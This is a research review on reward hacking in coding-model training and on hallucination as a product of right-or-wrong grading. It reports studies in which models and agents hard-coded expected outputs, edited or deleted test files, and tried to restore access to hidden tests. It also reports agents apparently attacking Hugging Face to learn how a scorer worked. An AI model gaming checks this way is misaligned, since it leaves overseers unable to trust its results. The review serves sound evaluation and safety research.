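In each of the seven unpenalised runs with a large gap, the policy passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of problems but all the tests on only one problem in 60. In the remaining unpenalised run, the policy passed the visible test on only 8% of problems and all the tests on none. Jiang and colleagues classify this run as honest because its gap was small, but it can hardly count as a success.

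The length penalty probably made the hard-coding worse. It is only 0.003 per 100 characters, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose all eight responses in a group pass the visible test, four by hard-coding the answer in 100 characters and four by solving the problem properly in 400. Their rewards differ by only 0.009, but after the division the short programs have an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1. Jiang and colleagues normalise rewards within each group in their main runs. If they also did so here, the reward favoured hard-coding once most responses passed.

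Neither set of runs rewarded the policy for passing hidden tests, so the experiment shows how badly a single visible test can fail as a reward but not how well a hidden suite would have worked.

In the larger runs, with Qwen3-8B, cheating accounted for 82% to 91% of passing solutions when there was no penalty. These results need even more caution because the prompt defined success to include recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs, so the model was partly following instructions.

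In the same runs, with strong penalties in place, 27% to 32% of attempts passed the visible test honestly, but only 16% to 17% were honest and also passed the hidden tests. Many of the honest programs were wrong in ways that the visible test missed. Training on a few visible tests therefore rewards ordinary mistakes as well as cheating, and a hidden suite would catch some of those mistakes.

### What held-out tests catch

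Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, used hidden tests to flag suspicious programs. They gave coding agents 154 hard competition problems, each in a folder with the problem, a blank solution, a file of tests and a script to run them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers had removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They flagged a program as suspicious if it passed every visible test but failed a held-out one.

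The three commercial agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human reviewers checked every program that an automated method had flagged. The table converts the reported percentages to counts, for programs that passed all the visible tests on the 145 problems with sound tests. It leaves out six Gemini runs in which the agent changed or deleted a test file but its program was correct.

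| Type of program | Also passed the held-out tests | Failed a held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 0 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 |
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 |

The held-out tests caught both hard-coded programs. Claude Code wrote two more hard-coded programs that failed even the visible tests. The heuristic programs were harder to catch, and three of the six passed both the visible and held-out tests. Heuristic programs use a shortcut that works on many inputs, such as solving small cases by brute force and returning 0 for large ones because 0 is usually right. The visible and held-out tests came from the same pool, so a pattern that the shortcut exploited in one set was likely to be in the other.

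Gabor and colleagues count four legitimate programs that each failed exactly one held-out test as false alarms, since none involved cheating. Some such programs were too slow, while others missed an edge case. The result looks better when the tests are used as a training reward, because a program that mishandles a case covered by the task is wrong, whatever its author intended, and should not earn full marks.

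Gabor and colleagues prefer to use a language model as the judge for finding cheats. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and, as far as they know, missed no cheats. But the reviewers did not check most of the programs that no method had flagged, so some cheats may have gone undetected. Gabor and colleagues later dropped the held-out tests when they tested a wider range of models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

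### When the tests check something the task never states

Hidden tests can also reject correct programs, because a test may require a particular error message, function name or way of breaking ties that isn't in the task. The policy then has to guess what the grader accepts, as in the rounding example. It could find this out if it were shown the tests.

The remaining nine EvilGenie problems have this kind of defect. In some, the grader accepts only one of many valid outputs, and in others the tests contradict the problem statement. In at least one case the accepted output follows no rule, so an agent has practically no way to pass without hard-coding the answer or changing the tests. The three agents hard-coded answers in 9 of their 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the others. Some of the apparent tendency to cheat may therefore be a reaction to bad tests.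 Hiding those tests would stop the hard-coding but leave agents with no honest way to pass.

Jiang and colleagues created the same conflict on purpose by adding problems whose visible tests contain a wrong expected value, so an honest program cannot pass them. In the runs with the weakest penalty, a hard-coded pass received a reward of about 0.6 and a failed attempt received slightly less than zero, so cheating still earned the most reward.

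Audits of well-known benchmarks suggest that such defects are common. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs that was meant to contain only sound problems from SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed to solve them. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower because the sample was not random, but those 82 make up 16% of the set. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind, to be broken.

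The first audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that has memorized the original fix has the details that the task leaves out, so it can pass a test that an equally capable model would fail without them. High scores on these problems may therefore reflect recall more than skill.

These audits count faulty tests in benchmarks and do not measure what a policy learns from training on them. Training tasks built the same way, by pairing a bug report with the tests from the original repair, would probably have the same faults, though perhaps at a different rate. If so, training would partly reward policies for predicting details that the bug report does not state.

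### Hidden tests as something to look for

Hiding the tests also means that the policy can earn more reward by finding them. In the rounding task, reading the hidden tests would raise the average reward from 0.70 to 1. A model that only writes text can do little to find them, but an agent that can open files, run commands and use a network may be able to.

In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Publishing the tests would remove the motive to look for them, but not the motive to learn about any other part of the scoring that stayed hidden.

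Ordinary feedback can also reveal hidden tests. In Jiang and colleagues' main runs, when a program failed, the policy received the first failing test, with its input and expected output, and could try again. Those tests were already visible. If a grader reported failures from a hidden suite this way, it would reveal one test per failed attempt, and the policy could hard-code its expected output.

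### Complete specifications

Much of the disagreement goes away if developers separate the requirements from the test inputs. They can state in the task how to break ties, which errors to raise and what to return for an empty list, while hiding the inputs used for grading. The policy then has the information it needs to write a correct program but cannot hard-code the answers. A few visible examples can help clarify the requirements, provided that the reward depends on other inputs.

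Gabor and colleagues used GPT-5 to search their 154 problems for faulty tests and found seven. They found two more while reading the agents' solutions, so the automated search had missed at least two.

When a task has several valid answers, developers can replace the stored output with a check that accepts all of them. Khalifa and colleagues' own measure of correctness in Countdown accepts any expression that reaches the target and uses each number once. Hiding such a check has little benefit because every expression that passes it is correct. The developer only has to stop the policy from editing it. Most programming tasks have no such complete check. Their tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, so hiding those tests can matter.

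### Larger hidden suites

More tests make a partly correct program less likely to pass. By the earlier formula, a program that is right on 90% of inputs passes ten random tests 35% of the time, but passes forty only about 1.5% of the time. The formula assumes that the tests are independent. That assumption failed for the EvilGenie heuristics, where thirty more tests of the same kind would not have caught a shortcut that works on that kind of input. New tests help most when they cover cases that the old ones left out.

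A larger test suite is also more likely to reject a correct program. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of depending on an unstated detail that a correct program gets wrong. The program then passes all of its tests about 90% of the time if there are ten, and about 67% of the time if there are forty. Adding tests when the specification is incomplete can therefore make the reward worse, so it makes sense to repair the specification first.

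Partial credit reduces this effect. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on software repairs with a reward based mostly on the share of tests it passes, although the final evaluation requires it to pass all of them. If one faulty test out of ten rejects a correct repair, the agent loses only part of the reward. However, an incomplete repair also earns some reward.

### Penalties for cheating

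Developers can also leave the tests visible and act against cheating directly. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any method they tried. A penalty for tampering with the files also worked, and it carried over to HumanEval, where stronger penalties reduced the rate of hard-coding from 38% to 15%.

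In Jiang and colleagues' larger runs, strong penalties based on the model's internal activations cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. A penalty based on the words in the code worked less well, because the monitor became another hidden grader that the policy learned to satisfy. The policy kept hard-coding but mostly stopped writing the comments that revealed it, and 46% of its passing solutions in the second half of training were cheats.

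### Leak audits

If developers hide the tests, they need to check that the tests stay hidden. Coding agents work through a harness, a program that builds their prompts, runs their commands and returns the results. In CoHARL, a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the harness while the policy trains. Claude could raise the reward by pasting the hidden tests into the prompt, so Chen and colleagues disabled access to the tests in the original harness and added a check that rejects an edit if it detects an attempt to restore access.

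They inspected the code of the five new harnesses admitted in their main run and found no access to hidden tests. In a separate search with the policy held fixed, the check rejected all six proposed harnesses for trying to restore access. Six proposals are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and because the check admitted none of them, the search cannot show how well the check separates harmful edits from useful ones. Still, the rejections suggest that the risk is more than theoretical.

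Chen and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting the code does not rule out other ways for information to reach the policy. One is the reward, because a policy that attempts the same task often enough can learn from its scores what the tests require.

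## The view that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Hiding an answer stops a model from copying it, but the model must still write something when it doesn't know the answer. If the grader gives "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake, a guess can't lower the score and may earn a point. This problem is central to Kalai and colleagues' September 2025 preprint on hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models make. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following April. Both versions argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to false statements, and that right-or-wrong scoring then discourages developers from replacing those statements with abstentions.

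### Why abstaining is never the best response

Suppose a model has the information that grading is right-or-wrong but not which responses the grader accepts. Here, a binary grader scores every response 1 or 0, with 0 for all abstentions and 1 for at least one other response. The model's uncertainty is then a probability distribution over binary graders. If the question asks for someone's birthday, there are 365 possible graders, ignoring leap years, and each accepts a different date. Kalai and colleagues state in their Observation 1 that, for any such distribution, no abstention has the highest expected score.

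The proof is short. Let $q(r)$ be the probability that the grader accepts response $r$. This is also the expected score of $r$, since the score can only be 1 or 0. Every possible grader accepts at least one response outside the set of abstentions $\mathcal{A}$, so the expected number of accepted answers is at least one:

$$\sum_{r \notin \mathcal{A}} q(r) \;\ge\; 1.$$

The sum has finitely many terms, so at least one is positive. The answer corresponding to that term has a positive expected score, while every abstention scores zero.

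The same sum implies that, with $N$ possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least $1/N$, so guessing it earns at least $1/N$ of a point on average. A model with no idea of the answer can expect 1/365 of a point from guessing someone's birthday and 1/4 of a point from guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question. Observation 1 applies equally to both cases, although the incentive to guess is about 90 times as large in the second.

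The proof does not depend on how the model works. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also covers models that can search the web, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

The proof assumes that every grader accepts some answer other than an abstention, which isn't true for some questions. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The reference answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that declines to name anyone earns the point.

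Observation 1 also does not cover how confidently an answer is worded. If the grader reads only the date, "7 March" and "possibly 7 March, but I'm guessing" earn the same reward, so right-or-wrong grading gives the model no reason to add or omit the warning. It does discourage vague answers. Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but a model that answered "sometime in autumn" would score zero on a question that asks for the date.

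### What a penalty for errors changes

Suppose the model's best guess at a birthday has a 30% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If the grader deducts a point for an error, answering earns $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$ points on average, so abstaining is better.

In general, let $p$ be the probability that the best answer is right and $L$ the penalty for an error. Answering beats abstaining when

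$$p - (1-p)L > 0,$$

which rearranges to

$$p > t, \qquad t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The number $t$ is called the correctness threshold. In *Abstention as an Action* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues credit the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition. The table gives the average score from answering at different levels of certainty. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | 30% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
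|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Solving the formula for the penalty gives $L = t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the chosen threshold. The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds, and the *Nature* version correctly pairs 0.75 with 3.

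A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty scheme. With $t = 0.75$, for example, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it computes the same advantages under both schemes, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change them.

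Choosing the threshold is the harder decision. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive penalty for wrong answers is consistent with that ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether a model should answer when it is 30% sure or 80% sure.

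### A hidden answer and a zero for abstaining

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. This incentive exists only when the model lacks the answer and abstaining scores no better than an error.

A model that has the answer, or can work it out, does best to answer under any of these penalties, because it is certain to be right. For a model that lacks the answer, any penalty, however small, sets a threshold, and the model does best to abstain when its chance of being right is below it. A penalty below 1 still rewards some answers that are probably false, because it puts the threshold under 50%. If an error loses half a point, for example, the threshold is one third, so a model that is 40% sure does best to answer.

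In the rounding task from earlier, writing "up" earns 0.70 on average and asking which convention applies earns 0. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer lowers the average for "up" to 0.40, so guessing still scores higher than asking. A penalty of 3 lowers it to −0.20, which makes asking the better response.

Kalai and colleagues exclude some hidden information of this kind from their definition of an error. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. Nobody can judge that answer from the prompt and response alone, and the preprint leaves such cases to future work. Observation 1 still covers them, because it allows any distribution over binary graders, including graders that differ only in what the user meant.

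Developers can sometimes supply the missing answer by giving the model search, which can find published facts, or by making the model more capable, so that it can derive more results. But no search will find an unlisted birthday, and putting the reference answer in the training prompt would teach the model little about questions that come without one. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring rule because developers always control it.

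### Why the guesses are false

Observation 1 explains why a model would guess, but not why its guesses are so often wrong or why its false answers are so specific. Kalai and colleagues attribute both to pretraining and argue that the problem would remain even if the training text contained no errors.

They compare writing a valid response with the apparently easier task of recognising one. Imagine a pool of responses in which half are valid and come from the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort this pool by accepting every response to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

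$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pool that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid responses. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own responses fall above the cutoff and how often the training text does.

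The factor of 2 arises because the model gives any error it wrongly accepts a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while the pool contains that error with probability only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. The model can also wrongly reject valid responses because it gives them too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training text does. The few valid responses below the cutoff each get at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they account for only a little of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

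A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about half a percentage point. Pretraining also keeps $\delta$ small, because if $\delta$ were large, the model could lower its pretraining loss just by raising or lowering the probability of everything above the cutoff.

A second bound applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A calibrated model's error rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. The model can only guess at a fact it has never seen, and calibration requires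 it to give answers about as often as answers appear in the training text.

The rough bound omits a correction that can be large. The full bound subtracts $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. If 20% of facts are seen once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text would not solve the problem, because each one marks something its writer didn't know, which may have little to do with what the model failed to learn. Rare facts also don't account for every false answer. Authors advertise their papers in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may store such facts poorly even after seeing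 them repeatedly.

These bounds apply to calibrated pretrained models. A program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise writes "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. Later training could in principle make a language model more like this program. Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not fully done so because of how answers are scored. Other researchers dispute this explanation.

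### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten score responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

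The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so even here an honest abstention may score below a flawed answer. Language-model graders also sometimes accept long responses that are wrong, which rewards bluffing further.

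Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this measure is no substitute for penalizing wrong answers. A model that answers every question wrongly still has a calibration error of zero if it states 0% confidence each time.

The survey covers prominent benchmarks rather than a random sample, and some of them have little to do with false facts. For example, IFEval asks for a summary of at least 300 words with no commas. A model that declines this task deserves no credit, but the task doesn't tempt it to invent a fact it doesn't know. The survey therefore supports the claim that right-or-wrong scoring dominates the best-known leaderboards, but it is weaker evidence of how much false information that scoring encourages.

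### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when it is unsure and one that guesses. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the guessing model ranks higher because it answers correctly every question the other model does, plus a few that it guesses right.

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini closely resemble this pair. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

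| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Correct, among questions answered | 21% | 43% |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's earlier figures, which Kalai and colleagues quoted when they announced the preprint, show the same pattern. In those figures, o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, while the GPT-5 model was right on 22% and wrong on 26%.

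A small penalty for errors reverses the ranking. In the table, o4-mini has 4.6 more correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5-mini but 56 more errors, so any penalty above about 0.08 of a point per error puts GPT-5-mini ahead. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 8%, far below the certainty most people would want before stating a birthday as fact. With a penalty of 1, however, even GPT-5-mini scores below zero, because fewer than half of its answers were right. It would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

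GPT-5-mini slightly overtook o4-mini in accuracy when the prompt told both to make their best guess. This suggests that the original gap in accuracy mostly did not reflect a gap in knowledge, although the models differ in more than their willingness to guess. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, whose newer model benefits from the proposed change in scoring, but the reversal follows from the published counts without relying on anyone's judgement.

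### From leaderboards to developers' choices

A benchmark score does not change a model's parameters, and Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue mainly that scores influence which models developers select. Developers compare scores when they choose data, architectures and training methods, and when they decide which model to release. If the version that guesses more scores higher each time, these choices can make guessing more common without anyone intending it.

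Some evidence supports this view. Google and OpenAI both advertise their models with results from the surveyed benchmarks. In Kalai and colleagues' tests of four leading models, a simple consistency check reduced wrong answers but also reduced accuracy, so a team judged on accuracy would have a reason to reject it. But the paper includes no example of a developer rejecting a safer method for this reason. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer most of SimpleQA and got fewer questions right than its predecessor, which is a counterexample to any strong version of the claim.

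Selection is also imprecise, because developers can choose only among the versions they have built, and each comparison mixes the effects of guessing with those of many other changes. A training reward acts on the model far more directly, at every step and on every response. Developers who train a model with a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else are using the leaderboards' scoring rule to update the model.

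### One GRPO step

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to one factual question. One is correct, three are abstentions and four are wrong. Under right-or-wrong grading, the mean reward is 0.125. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correct response has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the other seven has −0.125.

The update makes each wrong answer less likely by the same amount as an "I don't know". The pressure to guess appears only in the sum of the advantages. The five attempts to answer total $0.875 - 4 \times 0.125 = +0.375$, while the three abstentions total −0.375. Features that the attempts share, such as opening with a date instead of an apology, therefore become more likely.

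Other reward rules give the same eight responses very different advantages. The table adds two of them. One deducts a point for an error. The other, which *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses for questions its designers consider answerable, gives a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.

| | Right-or-wrong | Errors cost 1 | Abstaining costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response (1) | +0.875 | +1.375 | +1.25 |
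| Each abstention (3) | −0.125 | +0.375 | −0.75 |
| Each error (4) | −0.125 | −0.625 | +0.25 |
| Total for the five attempts | +0.375 | −1.125 | +2.25 |

In the last column, wrong answers have a positive advantage. The rule is meant to stop the model from refusing questions that it could solve, and Abstain-R1 balances it by rewarding abstention on unanswerable questions. But the model cannot see the designers' label for whether a question is answerable. A question can have a correct reference answer that the model has no means of finding, and the rule then pushes the model to invent an answer.

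### How strong the push is

A formula from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gives the average of this total over many groups. They study GRPO on tasks where a model chooses between two kinds of response, one of which the reward pays without checking. Applied to answering and abstaining under right-or-wrong grading, their result is

$$\text{average push towards answering} = (n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,p,$$

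where $n$ is the number of responses in a group, $h$ is the probability that the policy answers, and $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct. The formula assumes independent responses and advantages without division by the standard deviation. Its link to the parameters is simplest when the model decides whether to answer at the start of its response. A model that reasons first spreads that decision over many tokens.

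The push is never negative, so a training step on a single question is, on average, consistent with Observation 1. But the strength of the push depends heavily on the chance that the answer is right. For a policy that answers half the time in groups of eight, the push is about 0.53 when an answer has a 30% chance of being right and about 0.005 for a blind guess at a birthday.

Most groups of blind guesses provide no learning signal, because no response is correct and every advantage is zero. Even when the policy guesses a date in all eight responses, the chance that at least one is right is only about 2%. According to Observation 1, guessing is strictly better here, but the rewards during training rarely reflect this.

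The effect also depends on the starting model, because the factor $h(1-h)$ is zero for a policy that always abstains or always answers. A policy that always abstains gets zero reward every time and never learns to guess, while one that always answers produces no abstentions for training to compare with its answers. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore only shift the balance between answering and abstaining in a model that already does both.

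When errors carry a penalty, a group with no correct response can still provide a training signal. *EchoSpec* (2026) calculates the advantages under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. With three abstentions and five errors, each abstention has an advantage of about +1.29 and each error about −0.77, whatever the size of the penalty. Questions that provide no signal under right-or-wrong grading then train the model to abstain.

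With a penalty, $p - (1-p)L$ replaces $p$ in the formula above, so the average push changes direction exactly at the threshold $t$. This holds for each question taken separately. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, and Che and colleagues prove that under some conditions a penalty can then lead a policy to abstain even on questions it should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, questions don't conflict over abstention, because none of them pushes the policy towards abstaining.

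Because a model uses shared parameters to answer different questions, it could also learn to invent birthdays without ever being rewarded for one. Training on questions that it gets right 30% or 60% of the time strengthens its tendency to attempt an answer. If the model doesn't distinguish those questions from ones about strangers' birthdays, the tendency carries over to the birthdays. How far it carries over depends on how well the model can recognise what it doesn't know, which can't be determined from the arithmetic of a single group.

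A lucky guess at a date also receives the same 0.875 as a correct derivation. In mathematics, making the successful response more likely can strengthen a method that works on the next problem, so the model has less need to guess. Reinforcing a correct guess at one person's birthday doesn't teach the model a method for finding another's, but it can make the model more likely to give a date the next time it is asked for a birthday.

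## The view that hallucination has deeper causes than grading

A penalty for errors helps only if the model abstains on the right questions, which requires some internal sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that language models have no such sign. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that they have one, but that it is too weak for them to avoid errors without also withholding many correct answers.

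### A model of text

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns to predict the next token from the text so far. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that it therefore learns which words tend to occur together, but not what those words refer to. It places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because the words often appear in the same texts. Their term for the transformer is "coherence engine", meaning that it continues a text in a way that fits, whether or not the result is true.

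When the training text covers a subject well, a continuation that fits is usually true. But the network has to produce a next token even when coverage is thin, as with an obscure scholar's life, and the continuation that fits best is then a plausible invention. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that nothing inside the network distinguishes a weak pattern from a missing fact. A low token probability shows only that the wording has little precedent in the training text.

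Proponents of this view apply the same reasoning to abstention. Training can teach a model to write "I don't know", but the model will then write it in contexts that resemble the training examples, which may not be the ones where it lacks the answer. They accept that new incentives could prevent some false answers, but they don't accept that incentives could remove the underlying cause of hallucination.

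Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to pretraining and blame evaluation for their persistence, but proponents of this view describe them as blaming hallucination mainly on evaluation. The two sides differ more clearly on architecture. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis does not rely on transformers or next-word prediction, so it would also apply to other kinds of network.

### The Licensing Oracle

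The experimental evidence comes from an earlier paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov's *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). They generated 17,726 questions with answers from data on 9,538 US rivers in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Their "oracle" is a program that checks a model's answer before the user sees it. It splits the answer into simple facts, such as a river and a state it crosses, and looks for each one among 118,047 stored facts. If a fact is missing or breaks a rule, the user gets "I don't know" instead. In their tests, no unsupported claim got through and every abstention was appropriate. A smaller test on philosophers gave the same result.

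Those perfect scores follow largely from the definitions. The paper counts an abstention as appropriate if the stored facts do not support the claim, and the oracle abstains for the same reason. Any model would score perfectly with this check, provided that the program extracts its claims correctly, as the evaluation assumes. In effect, the finished system can use the reference answers that normally only the grader has. This can be a sensible design where a reliable database exists, but the scores are little evidence of what a model can do without one.

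To test abstention without the oracle, Ackermann and Emanuilov trained Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, to imitate answers in which "I don't know" replaced the wrong ones. Afterwards, 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, which they describe as barely better than chance. But random abstentions would be appropriate 50% of the time only if half the questions called for abstention. Before this training, the model was wrong on 83% of the questions it attempted, so chance may have been far from 50%.

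The training may also have gone badly. Another copy of Gemma, trained on the whole dataset to improve its recall, fell from 16.7% to 8.5% accuracy, although its training data apparently included the test questions. Each result comes from a single run.

Neither experiment changed a reward, so neither supports the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination persists even when incentives encourage abstention. The results may have been affected by a weakness of imitation data that Yona and colleagues point out. Whether "I don't know" is the right response depends on what the model can answer correctly at the time, and training changes that while the examples stay fixed. A penalty in reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the grader scores the model's current answers.

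### Signals of correctness inside the model

Ackermann and Emanuilov write that "I do not know" has "no internal correlate" in a transformer. Researchers can test this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) as input. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues recorded the activations of six open models at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it did not, then scored each new question by where its activations fell along the line between the two averages.

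The researchers report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range across the six models. The researchers trained the probe and the text classifier only on trivia questions.

| Test questions | Probe | Model's stated confidence | Classifier that sees only the question text |
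|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier did well on trivia, but the probe beat it in 17 of 18 comparisons on the three other factual sets. The activations therefore seem to hold information about what the particular model can answer, beyond the difficulty of the topic. The probe was close to useless for school mathematics.

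Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The probe generally scored those questions even lower than the ones the models got wrong. For one Mistral model, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein. These scores are what one would expect if models abstain partly in response to an internal signal. A probe alone shows only a correlation, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite work by Ferrando and colleagues in which similar signals causally affected refusals.

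Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that such a signal measures familiarity, not knowledge. That may be true, but a penalty for errors needs only a signal that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. Familiarity can provide that signal because models are usually more accurate about familiar facts.

Evidence from longer tasks is mixed. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model would write a correct program before the model had written any tokens, and prompt length did not explain the result. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a signal of error at the end of a model's reasoning, but describes the signal in its subtitle as "diagnostic, not causal".

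Other results suggest that simpler clues explain part of what probes find. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in the reasoning, activations add little to a baseline that includes question difficulty when comparing answers to different questions, but they still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a simple length rule in all 20 runs of one evaluation.

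A model can also hold the right answer and still write a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the cases where the model had output a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. However, the prompt contained the value, and a probe could not recover a fact the model had never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

Together, these results are evidence against the claim that transformers have no usable signal, at least for short factual questions, but they also show that the signal is far from perfect.

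### Calibration and discrimination

Yona and colleagues base their argument on that imperfection. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, but the model may still lack discrimination, which is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

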